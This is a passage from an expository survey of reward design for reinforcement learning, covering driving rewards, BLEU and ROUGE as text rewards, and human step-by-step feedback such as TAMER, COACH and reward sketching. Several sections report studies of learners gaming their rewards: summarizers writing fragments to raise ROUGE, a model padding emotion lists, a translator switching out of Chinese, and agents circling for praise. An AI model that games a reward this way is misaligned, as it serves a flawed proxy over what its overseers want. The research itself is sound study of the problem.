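Some recent rewards are still very lenient about collisions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for each collision, and the car can keep going afterwards. A car that hits another and still arrives earns 0.25, more than it would earn by staying put. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) also gives 1 point for the goal, but it draws the basic collision penalty at random from 0 to 3 and adds to that penalty a tenth of the car's speed in metres per second. At 10 metres per second, the largest penalty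 is 4. Leaving aside the smaller terms, four successful trips would then offset one that ends in a crash.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Eight of the research teams in the audit told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards. Much like designers of walking robots, all eight used *trial and error*, changing the terms or their weights until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

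Tuning can catch obvious mistakes. The audit found no car that circled for points as the bicycle did, and Knox and colleagues suspect that tuning had removed such faults. But a designer who watches a few drives is unlikely to notice that the reward makes a crash every kilometre acceptable. Tuning can also fit the reward to one learning program, which makes comparisons with other programs unfair.

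Booth, Knox and colleagues studied these effects directly in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). In their survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then ran experiments with a small game called Hungry Thirsty, in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for the game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

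Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With one reward function, agents averaged about 12,600 points over all of training at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 at 0.8.

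The 5,196 functions included many poor ones, because the researchers had removed only the obviously wrong ones. They also tested 107 functions that experts had written and that worked in easy layouts of the game. Across pairs of learning programs, the correlations between rankings were between −0.08 and 0.25. With so few functions, most of these results were not statistically significant, but they give little reason to expect a reward tuned for one program to suit another.

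In a separate study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward function, a learning program and its settings for the same game. The experts had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed an in-depth course on it, and 17 were doctoral students. They tried about four reward functions each on average.

- Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in some layouts. Twenty-five of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.
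- Of 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had already tried another that did much better with at least one of three standard learning programs.
- All but one added shaping, although every available program could learn from a plain reward of 1 for not being hungry.

People wrote invalid rewards mainly because they rated each situation separately. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and −1 for being both. This ranking seems sensible, but the learner adds up the rewards. The best policy is therefore to stay at the water, keep drinking and never eat, which earns up to 60 points (0.3 on each of 200 steps). An agent that leaves to find food risks getting −1 per step if it becomes thirsty on the way. Overall, 83% of participants rated situations this way, and only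 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

The participants had only an hour, and many were still students, so experienced driving researchers might do better. But the game had an exact score and at most 36 squares, whereas driving researchers have no score that everyone accepts.

### Checking a reward by comparing whole trips

The audit exposed faulty per-step rewards by comparing whole trips. People only had to agree that a parked car was better than a crash, without deciding what a metre of progress or a lane change was worth. This supports the claim that people can judge whole outputs more easily than steps, though this comparison is particularly easy.

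Comparing individual trips also has a limit, because someone who watches two drives can say which is better but can't tell whether a car crashes every 2,000 kilometres or every 75,000. Two of the nine rewards ranked the crash below the parked car but still set the acceptable crash rate far too high, which Knox and colleagues found by using crash statistics.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns the audit's check into a score, which can also cover comparisons involving risk. In the paper's example, a successful drive earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward ranks it above parking. A person would probably choose to park. If so, the two rankings of these four options agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the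 score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for the game Hungry Thirsty. They picked the function that trained better agents 93% of the time with the score and 65% of the time without it. The "expert" ranking behind the score came from the game's own points, so the study shows that correct comparisons are useful but doesn't show that people make them correctly.

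Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used real human judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips of a simulated spacecraft landing. Eleven practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function for the task. All could check whether their weights gave the preferred clip in each pair a higher return, and six also saw an overall score for agreement with the researcher's preferences. Spacecraft trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. Both groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. People who saw the score also reported a workload about 30% lower, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. Muslimani and colleagues therefore trained a reward model directly on the comparisons,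 so that nobody had to tune the weights by hand.

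## Why is there no obvious reward for each word of a text?

A driving simulator can measure metres travelled and count collisions at every step, which gives the designer of a reward at least a starting point. A program can also count the words and sentences in a text, but these counts are a poor measure of whether the text is good. The value of a word also depends on words the model hasn't written yet.

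Suppose a medical trial has failed and a model has to report this in one sentence, which earns 1 point if it is true and 0 if it is false. So far the model has written "the trial did not". Adding "succeed" would make the sentence true, and adding "fail" would make it false. The word "not" is worth an average of 0.75 points if the model would write "succeed" three times out of four and "fail" otherwise, but 0 points if it would always write "fail".

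*An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016) defines the value of a token as the score to expect if the model writes that token and then continues as it normally would. The definition is exact, but it doesn't give each word a fixed value, because the value depends on the model that will write the rest of the text and changes as that model learns.

Which word should come next also depends on the words already written. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) give an example in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It involves a training method that sometimes feeds a model its own words but always trains it to produce the word a human writer used in the same position. If the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the method teaches the model to write "walk" again, because "walk" is the fifth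 word of the human text.

### What a reward at the end can express

Nobody can assign a reward to single words in advance, but a designer can still give the model an exact goal. Once the model writes its last token, the state contains the whole text, so the reward for that step can be any function of the text, such as a measure of accuracy, repetition or rhyme. Bahdanau and colleagues treat this as the special case in which every reward except the last is zero.

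The learner still faces the credit assignment problem, and someone has to supply the final score. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, doubts that anyone can score a generated text exactly, because no single objective number can represent its value. Gehrmann says researchers have typically trained text-generating models by imitation for this reason and because the number of possible texts is enormous.

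### Likelihood, the signal that every word does have

Imitation provides a signal for each word. At each position in a human text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the human wrote, and the total loss is the sum over all positions. A 48-token summary therefore provides 48 separate signals. This feedback is as dense as any of the robot rewards, and it requires no hand-written list of terms and weights.

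But it measures only how well the model predicts human text. Suppose two models are predicting the last word of the human sentence "the trial did not succeed", and both give "succeed" a probability of 0.1. One gives the remaining 0.9 to "work", so it would usually write a harmless synonym. The other gives it to "fail", so it would usually write a falsehood. Both have the same loss, −ln 0.1 or about 2.3, because the loss depends only on the probability of the human's word. Stiennon and colleagues raise this objection to likelihood training, which they say doesn't distinguish made-up facts from the choice of a synonym.

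Every real model imitates human writing imperfectly, and the loss doesn't steer its errors towards harmless words. This objection should weaken as models improve, because a model that matched human writing perfectly would make up facts only as often as people do. Stiennon and colleagues add that likelihood training pushes the model to imitate the bad summaries in its data.

Another problem is that the model learns from human text but has to continue its own text when people use it, so one mistake can lead to others. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) points out that ordinary likelihood training also doesn't teach the model to rank one wrong translation above another, because it never shows the model a wrong translation.

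Likelihood could also be used to score text that a model wrote itself. Stiennon and colleagues tested this with *labelers*, people they hired to choose the better of two summaries. When both summaries came from a model trained on human feedback, the labelers preferred the one with the higher likelihood at most half the time. Calculating the likelihood with a larger model didn't reliably help.

### Counting the words a text shares with a reference

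Another way to get a final score is to compare the model's text with a *reference*, a text that someone else has written for the same task. BLEU, a translation measure from 2002, counts how many of the model's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also occur in the reference. It penalizes translations that are too short. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, mostly does the reverse and counts how much of the reference appears in the summary. As defined in *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency* (Cao, 2021), ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with gaps.

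Here is how four sentences compare with the reference "the trial did not succeed":

| Model's sentence | Words recovered | Word pairs recovered | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trial did succeed | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | No |
| the trial did not work | 4 of 5 | 3 of 4 | Yes |
| the study failed | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | Yes |
| succeed not did trial the | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 | Not a sentence |

The false sentence matches four times as many words as the true paraphrase "the study failed". If we count pairs of words instead, the scrambled sentence scores lower, but the false sentence still scores higher than the paraphrase.

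We can turn the word score into a dense reward by rewarding each word with the amount it adds to the score. In "the trial did succeed", each of the four words gets 0.2. In "the study failed", "the" gets 0.2 and the other two words get nothing. A learner would get information at every step, but much of it would be misleading. "Succeed" gets the same reward in the false sentence as in the reference, while "failed", the word that makes the paraphrase true, gets nothing. Leaving "not" out of the reference sentence lowers the total reward by 0.2, the same as leaving out "the".

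Many versions of ROUGE also measure precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference. The combined score, called F1, is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the share of the reference recovered. The paraphrase does even worse on F1. Its score falls from 0.33 after "the" to 0.29 after "the study" and 0.25 after "the study failed", so the learner would have scored higher by stopping after one word.

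Such accidents partly cancel out when researchers compare two systems by averaging a metric over thousands of texts, but a reward has to score one text at a time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* raises this problem with BLEU, a metric designed for whole collections of translations, and instead uses a modified score for single sentences.

### Training models on BLEU and ROUGE

Bahdanau and colleagues built a per-token reward of this kind for translation. After each word, they calculated a version of BLEU for the unfinished translation and paid the model the change since the previous word:

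reward for word t = BLEU(first t words) − BLEU(first t − 1 words)

This is potential-based shaping, with the BLEU score of the unfinished translation as the potential, so it leaves the best policy unchanged. It makes the reward denser but keeps every fault of BLEU. Bahdanau and colleagues found that it helped moderately. They also trained a *critic*, a second network that was given the reference translation as input and predicted the value of each possible next token.

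Other researchers rewarded the model only at the end of each text. Ranzato and colleagues used BLEU scores as the reward for translations and ROUGE-2 scores for headlines. With around 10,000 words to choose from at every step, a model that began by writing at random had little chance of improving. They therefore first trained the model to maximize the likelihood of reference texts, then used reinforcement learning for only the last two or three words of each text, and gradually extended this to the whole text. Paulus, Xiong and Socher rewarded summaries of news articles for their ROUGE-L scores in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017).

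The table compares each model after likelihood training alone with the same kind of model after reinforcement learning.

| Study | Task | Metric | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranzato and colleagues | Headlines | ROUGE-2: 13.0 → 16.2 | None |
| Ranzato and colleagues | German to English | BLEU: 17.7 → 20.7 | None |
| Bahdanau and colleagues | English to French | BLEU: 29.3 → 30.9 | None |
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* | English to French | BLEU: 40.35 → 41.16 | Quality out of 6: 4.46 → 4.44 |
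| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE reward only | News summaries | ROUGE-1: 38.3 → 41.2 | Readability out of 10: 6.76 → 4.18; relevance: 7.14 → 6.32 |
| Paulus and colleagues, ROUGE reward and likelihood | News summaries | ROUGE-1: 38.3 → 39.9 | Readability: 6.76 → 7.04; relevance: 7.14 → 7.45 |

The metric rose every time, but where people rated the results, they saw an improvement only when the training combined ROUGE with likelihood.

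Even without human ratings, results from Ranzato and colleagues give reason to doubt ROUGE and BLEU as measures of a headline. Their headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.8 on BLEU, well below the 8.2 of the model trained on likelihood alone. Training on BLEU instead raised the BLEU score to 9.3. If both metrics measured headline quality well, improving one shouldn't have lowered the other so much. One of their sample headlines also shows an error that counting words can miss. The article reported a warning that Greece risked bankruptcy if it didn't take radical measures, but the headline began "greece does not take radical measures", which states the condition as a fact.

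BLEU was a fair guide to which translation system was better until Google's researchers trained a system on it with reinforcement learning. They had people rate 500 translations from each system side by side. An older, phrase-based system scored 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 with the raters. A neural network trained on likelihood scored 3.35 BLEU points and 0.59 rating points higher. At that rate, the further 0.81 BLEU points from reinforcement learning should have raised the rating by about 0.14, but it fell by 0.02.

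*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* offers three possible explanations: the sample was small, the gain may have been too small for people to notice, and BLEU may not match what raters value. The experiment can't distinguish between them. The researchers were doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of their tests on Google's production data.

The result from Paulus and colleagues is much harder to dismiss. Five people rated each summary for 100 articles, and training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE-1 score and the least readable text. For an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, the ROUGE-trained model's summary scored 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the model trained on likelihood, even though it broke down into fragments such as "The race. To lead 2,000 laps." The likelihood model's summary was easier to read, but it stated that Button had been in Azerbaijan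 for the first time since 2013, which appears to be made up.

Combining the two signals improved readability, probably because likelihood training penalizes word sequences people wouldn't write. Google's system also included some likelihood training, which may be why its translations stayed readable. But Paulus and colleagues asked for ratings of readability and relevance, not accuracy, and their combined model's summary of the Button article still contained the sentence "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain."

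### ROUGE against a learned reward

Stiennon and colleagues could test ROUGE more directly because they had collected tens of thousands of human choices between summaries. When both summaries came from models trained only on likelihood, labelers preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human feedback, they did so about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The team's reward models, trained on human choices, still agreed with the labelers on 62% of these harder pairs.

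The references are a likely reason for the drop. ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles the one the Reddit user wrote, but labelers generally preferred the human-feedback models' summaries to those references. Once a model's summaries are better than the references, making them more similar to the references no longer improves them.

Reference summaries can be worse than people assume. On the news articles that Paulus and colleagues had also used, the labelers rated the first three sentences of an article above its reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases where the labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from the news sites' "highlights," whose writers could assume readers had seen the headline.

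A metric can also match people's judgments of ordinary summaries but fail when a learner optimizes it hard. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues generated many summaries of the same post, kept the one with the highest score, and had people compare it with the reference summary. Choosing from more summaries, up to 2,048, optimizes the metric harder. Only the metric's ranking of the summaries affects the choice, so the scale of its scores doesn't matter. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than choosing by the learned reward models, and at a substantially lower level of human approval.

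The learned reward was also only an approximation of what people wanted. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers very hard against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences. Still, a learned reward could be optimized further than ROUGE before it failed.

### Automatic metrics as rewards since 2025

Recent models still exploit flaws in automatic metrics. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name emotions by rewarding it for matching words in a reference list. Synonyms didn't affect the score, and each extra word was another chance of a match, so the model wrote long lists. The researchers added length penalties, one of which cuts the reward to a quarter when the model lists eight words and the reference has two.

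*MO-GRPO* (2025) describes a failure in training models to translate into Chinese with a reward that combined two automatic metrics. Under a standard training method, one model often produced text that wasn't Chinese, because this raised one of the two scores. A GPT model rated the trained model's translations well below those from before training. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews and replies to them, uses BLEU and ROUGE only as secondary diagnostics because they measure matches in surface wording.

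Some newer metrics are themselves neural networks trained on human ratings. Gehrmann argues that these are closely related to reward models, and that researchers in each field pay too little attention to the other. As evidence, Gehrmann tested a small translation metric from 2022 on difficult pairs of translations that people had already rated. For English to Chinese, it picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for the much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, it scored 59% to GPT-4o's 77%. Because such a metric is trained on people's ratings, it can replace word counting but not human judgement.

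Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether word overlap can work as a reward for today's models. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained models to give long answers to open questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. Their larger model scored 3.59 before this training. Its score fell to 3.37 when the reward was ROUGE-L and to 3.49 when it was BERTScore, which compares a neural network's representations of meaning. It rose to 3.98 when the reward came from a small model that had learned from about 19,000 rated answers. Their smaller model started at 3.21 and scored 2.62, 2.47 and 3.74 with the same three rewards.

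Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, got much better results from BLEU. They first checked it against users' choices on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. With five references for each question, all written by language models, BLEU agreed with the users 74.2% of the time. This was only a few percentage points below two strong reward models, and well above the 65.1% from always choosing the longer answer.

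They then used BLEU as a reward to train a model with 7 billion parameters. Its average score across four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when it was trained on a reward model. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of the pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

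The quality of the references probably explains much of the disagreement. A reward for resembling the reference helps when the reference is better than what the model would otherwise write. Both studies also trained models to imitate their references. In the study by Li and colleagues, this lowered the larger model's rating from 3.59 to 2.59, which suggests that its own answers were already better than the references, at least as judged by GPT-4. Those references included answers from Reddit and an older OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues started from models with little or no training in following instructions, and imitation raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.3 to 40.0.

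The agreement figures in *BLEUBERI* fit this explanation. BLEU agreed with users more than 72% of the time when its single reference came from a strong model, but only 60.9% of the time when the reference came from a very small model, which is worse than always choosing the longer answer. It also did poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers can share few symbols.

This makes BLEU an easy reward to compute when good references are available, and the designer doesn't have to assign a value to each word. But a person or another model must first write a good complete answer, and the learner gets no credit for writing a better one.

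## Can people score each step themselves?

A reward based on references requires someone to write a good answer first. People could instead watch the learner and score each movement or word as it comes. The obvious objection is that this would take too long.

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used 193 hours of recordings of a robot arm at DeepMind to teach it tasks such as stacking a green object on a red one. The arm makes ten decisions a second, so the recordings contain 7.0 million steps. A person who spent one second scoring each step would need 1,944 hours, about a year of full-time work, and would have to start again for the next task.

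But people don't have to rate every step. For the stacking task, they rated 1,201 attempts of up to 200 steps each, and Cabi and colleagues trained a reward model on these ratings to score everything else. The sample is at most 240,200 steps, or 3.4% of the total, which would take 67 hours to rate at one second per step. The annotators were much faster, rating hundreds of steps a minute. At 300 a minute, the sample would take about 13 hours and the full set of recordings about 390.

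Comparisons save time in the same way. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, note that learning to play a video game can take millions of samples, while the method of Christiano and colleagues can need human feedback on as little as 1% of the program's actions. Saving people's time is therefore a good reason to train a reward model, whether they judge whole outputs or single steps. The choice between the two depends on what people can judge.

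### TAMER: feedback while the learner acts

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A trainer watches the program on a screen and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The program learns to predict the feedback this trainer would give for each action in each state, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It learns nothing when the trainer presses neither key, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

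Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learner, the program doesn't add up the future feedback it expects. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing the key. A Tetris player can see that a badly placed piece will cause trouble later, so the trainer does the credit assignment instead of the program, which would otherwise have to wait for the trouble and trace it back to that piece.

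This works only if the program knows which action the trainer meant. In the experience of Knox and Stone, people can label individual steps that are several seconds apart, but not when there are several steps a second. For faster tasks, TAMER divides each key press among recent steps, according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. In one experiment the program acted about every 0.15 seconds, and the researchers assumed that a trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If a key press comes just as a step ends, the credit divides like this:

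| When the step happened | Time inside the 0.2–0.6 second window | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds before the press | None | 0% |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 25% |
| 0.30–0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 37.5% |

The trainer is really scoring a short stretch of behaviour, which the program converts into estimates for single steps.

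That experiment used Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top of one. Nineteen people trained it. On average, their cars reached the top sooner than those of a standard reinforcement learner tuned to learn within three attempts. For the first five attempts, they also beat a learner tuned over 20 attempts, which then caught up. The four trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the other fifteen.

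Tetris is slower, because one step is the placement of a whole piece. Human feedback trained programs to play it very quickly, but only to a modest standard. Nine people trained programs that cleared an average of 66 lines a game by the third game. Among the earlier learning programs that Knox and Stone found, the closest result at that point was about 42 lines, but that program had lost the skill by its fifth game and never recovered it. Another learned nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could make the program any better.

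A trainer's skill doesn't necessarily limit how well the program performs. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), which used a neural network to predict the trainer's feedback, nine people each spent 15 minutes training a program to play a bowling video game. Every program scored at least as well as its trainer. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this sort of feedback to a sports coach's, which can help an athlete even if the coach couldn't perform at the same level.

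### COACH: the same step gets praise or blame

TAMER treats a trainer's feedback as depending only on the action and the situation. Knox and Stone suspected that this wasn't quite right, since trainers may raise their standards as the program improves.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the suspicion with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to walk to a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing any green ones. They watched three walks and rated every move between −50 and 50. On the first two walks, the dog went straight through the green squares for one group, avoided them by a needlessly long route for another, and took the best route for the rest. On the third walk, it took the long route for everyone.

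The researchers compared the ratings for the first move of that third walk, which was the same for everyone. The average rating was 9.8 from people who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the mediocre dog, and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog. A fixed reward can't be both positive and negative, so these people weren't reporting one.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles an *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

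A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from state s onward. Suppose the bad, mediocre and good routes are worth 2, 6 and 10 points. The mediocre route then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for a dog that always takes the bad route, and 6 − 10 = −4 for a dog that always takes the good one.

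The formula predicts the change of sign, but it doesn't fit the middle group. A mediocre dog that takes its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet it got the lowest average rating. Perhaps people were annoyed that it hadn't improved.

The researchers built a learning method called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. It uses each piece of feedback directly as an estimate of the advantage and makes recent actions more or less likely accordingly. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, including following a ball and moving back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach.

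People can't rate each 33-millisecond wheel command, and COACH didn't require them to. The trainer could give a score of −1, +1 or +4, and the program applied it to actions taken at least about 0.2 seconds earlier. For −1 and +1, the effect halved with roughly every half second further back. For +4, it faded so slowly that an action from two minutes earlier would still get about 70% of the full effect. The trainer gave +4 after using the ball to lead the robot to the cylinder, to reinforce everything the robot had done on the way. The +4 was feedback on a complete attempt, even though COACH is usually classed with step-by-step feedback.

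TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills, partly because it forgot earlier lessons. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced the problem deliberately. They gave the robot many quick rewards for staying still near the ball. When they later gave it a single reward for staying still, it drove forward. Suppose the program estimates that staying is worth 10 points and driving is worth 5. If a person then praises the robot for staying with a reward of 1, the estimate for staying falls because the reward is lower than 10. If the estimate falls below 5, the robot drives off even though it was praised for staying.

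The opposite misunderstanding occurs if a trainer gives TAMER ordinary rewards and leaves it to work out the consequences. TAMER then learns a bad policy because it maximizes only the immediate reward, according to *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021). A designer therefore has to know what a trainer means by a score, which can vary with the task, the person and the instructions.

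### Why adding up people's ratings fails

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) examined what happens when a learner adds up the scores. They used a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four squares are flowerbeds. A dog that starts in the bottom left corner should go up twice, then right twice.

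In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 single moves, each by a different dog. The scale ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1). The researchers then looked for loops that would earn a dog more reward than punishment. They also asked each person which mixtures of punishment and reward a dog would like, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, so they didn't have to assume the numbers on the scale were exact. Thirty-six of the 39 people had created at least one loop with a net reward.

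One loop goes up twice and right once, then down through two flowerbeds and back to the start. People's ratings for its six moves added up to +1.20 on average, so four laps earn 4.8 points. The correct walk has only four moves and can earn at most 4 points before the dog goes indoors. A dog that wanted as many points as possible would therefore keep circling, like the bicycle that circled for its progress reward, though here the rewards came from people judging each move rather than from a formula.

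The ratings weren't careless. Fifteen people mostly rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, which is a sensible way to tell someone what to do. Another 16 seemed to rate the square the dog stepped onto, so they praised the dog for walking along the path even in the wrong direction. Most of these 16 had correctly described the goal of reaching the house. Ho's team repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half using only physical rewards and punishments and half using only spoken ones. The results were almost the same, with 36 of 40 people in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second creating a loop.

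People gave less praise as a dog improved, which fits the findings behind COACH. In a version where one dog learned the route and then walked it perfectly for seven days, the six-move loop earned an average of only 0.19 by the end, which was not reliably different from zero, though people still rewarded the correct moves along the way.

In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained actual learning programs over ten simulated days. Some programs used feedback to infer which actions the teacher wanted, and people could teach them the whole task. Others used it as a reward to maximize. These generally learned to stay on the path, but then tended to collect praise there without going into the house, and people didn't respond by reducing the praise. The programs that were better at maximizing reward usually learned the task less well.

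Rewards could have taught those programs. In simulations, a teacher succeeded with every type of learner by giving a large reward for entering the house and punishing walking backwards or into the flowerbeds, but people didn't teach that way. The experts who wrote rewards for the game Hungry Thirsty made a similar mistake when they rated each situation separately and forgot that the learner would add up the ratings.

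The participants were online workers training cartoon dogs and, in one version, a cartoon child, so the exact proportions may not apply elsewhere. Still, the results give a good reason not to use people's step scores directly as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. Treating each score as a judgment of one action, as TAMER does, removes the incentive to go round in circles. It wouldn't make the ratings from people who praised every step on the path usable, because those ratings don't indicate which direction is right.

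### Drawing a robot's progress

People who score robot attempts can avoid some of these problems by working from a recording. In *reward sketching*, a method from Cabi and colleagues, a person moves through the video of an attempt and draws a curve beneath it. The curve's height, from 0 to 1, shows how far the robot seems to have got with the task, and the top of the scale is reserved for success. Reaction time no longer matters, because the annotator can stop or go back.

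The annotators judged the scene in each frame rather than the command the robot had just issued. The scene is much easier to judge, since anyone can see that the arm is holding the green object above the red one. Their scores also resemble the potential that designers struggled to write as a formula, although here the height of the curve was itself the reward.

Different annotators largely agreed on which moments of an attempt were better than others, but they often used the scale differently, so one person's 0.4 might be another's 0.6. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of the scores, not their exact values. If the curve was more than 0.2 higher at one moment than at another in the same attempt, the model had to score the first moment at least 0.1 higher. It also had to separate successful frames from unsuccessful ones.

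The trained arm lifted familiar objects in 80% of its attempts and stacked them in 60%. With green objects it had never seen, it succeeded in 50% of attempts at lifting and 40% at stacking. Each percentage comes from only ten starting positions. In another experiment, an arm learned within eight hours to plug in a USB key more than 80% of the time. It started with 100 human demonstrations, which people had sketched, and needed about 65 more sketches during training.

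Early versions of the reward model sometimes gave high scores to behaviour nobody wanted, and the arm exploited this. People then sketched rewards for those attempts and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times for each task. Cabi and colleagues showed that sketches can train a useful reward, but they didn't compare sketches with judgements of whole attempts, so their results don't show which works better.

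The researchers say sketching would also be hard to use where speed matters or the movement repeats, as in walking. A stacking arm gets closer to finishing as it works, but no moment of a good walk is closer to completion than another.

### Marking the wrong words

Text doesn't move, so readers can take as long as they need on each word. In translation, people usually correct the machine's output. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, tested a method that takes less effort, in which people only click on or highlight the wrong words. Ten people, mostly translation students, worked on English talks that a program had translated into German.

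Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, a difference of 42 seconds after adjusting for sentence length and other factors. That works out to roughly 10 seconds for marking and 50 for correcting.

The marks were also less consistent than the corrections. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between different people was 0.20 for marking and 0.54 for correcting. When the same person saw a sentence twice, it was 0.52 for marking and 0.82 for correcting. These figures compare only the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, so people could agree on the share but choose different words.

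The marks still contained useful information. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the translation program to make unmarked words more likely, with a weight of +0.5, and marked words less likely, with a weight of −0.5. They also tried giving every word in a sentence the same weight, based on the share of words marked, to test whether the position of the marks mattered. The table includes METEOR, another measure of similarity to a reference translation.

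| Feedback used for training | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Marks on randomly chosen words | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| One weight per sentence, from people's marks | 24.5 | 43.8 |
| People's marks on words | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| A fifth of the corrections, for about the same effort as marking | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| All the corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |

Marking was worth the time it took, but knowing where the errors were added only 0.1 points on BLEU and 0.4 on METEOR over knowing how many there were. The sentence scores in this test were unusually careful because people had gone through the words to produce them, so a quick overall rating might have done worse. The sentences were also fairly short, which limits how much a learner gains from knowing where the errors are.

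*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) found a clearer benefit for long answers to questions. People marked three categories of error, at different levels of detail, and the researchers trained a separate reward model for each category. Models trained on these rewards did better in every category than models trained on preferences between whole answers, in both human and automatic evaluations. The benefit may have been clearer than in translation because the texts were longer or because each kind of error had its own score, since the comparison changed both where the feedback applied and what it described.

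With separate scores, the designer also has to choose again how much weight each one gets. The three reward models competed with one another, and changing their weights changed how the language model wrote. The researchers reasonably present this as a way to suit different users.

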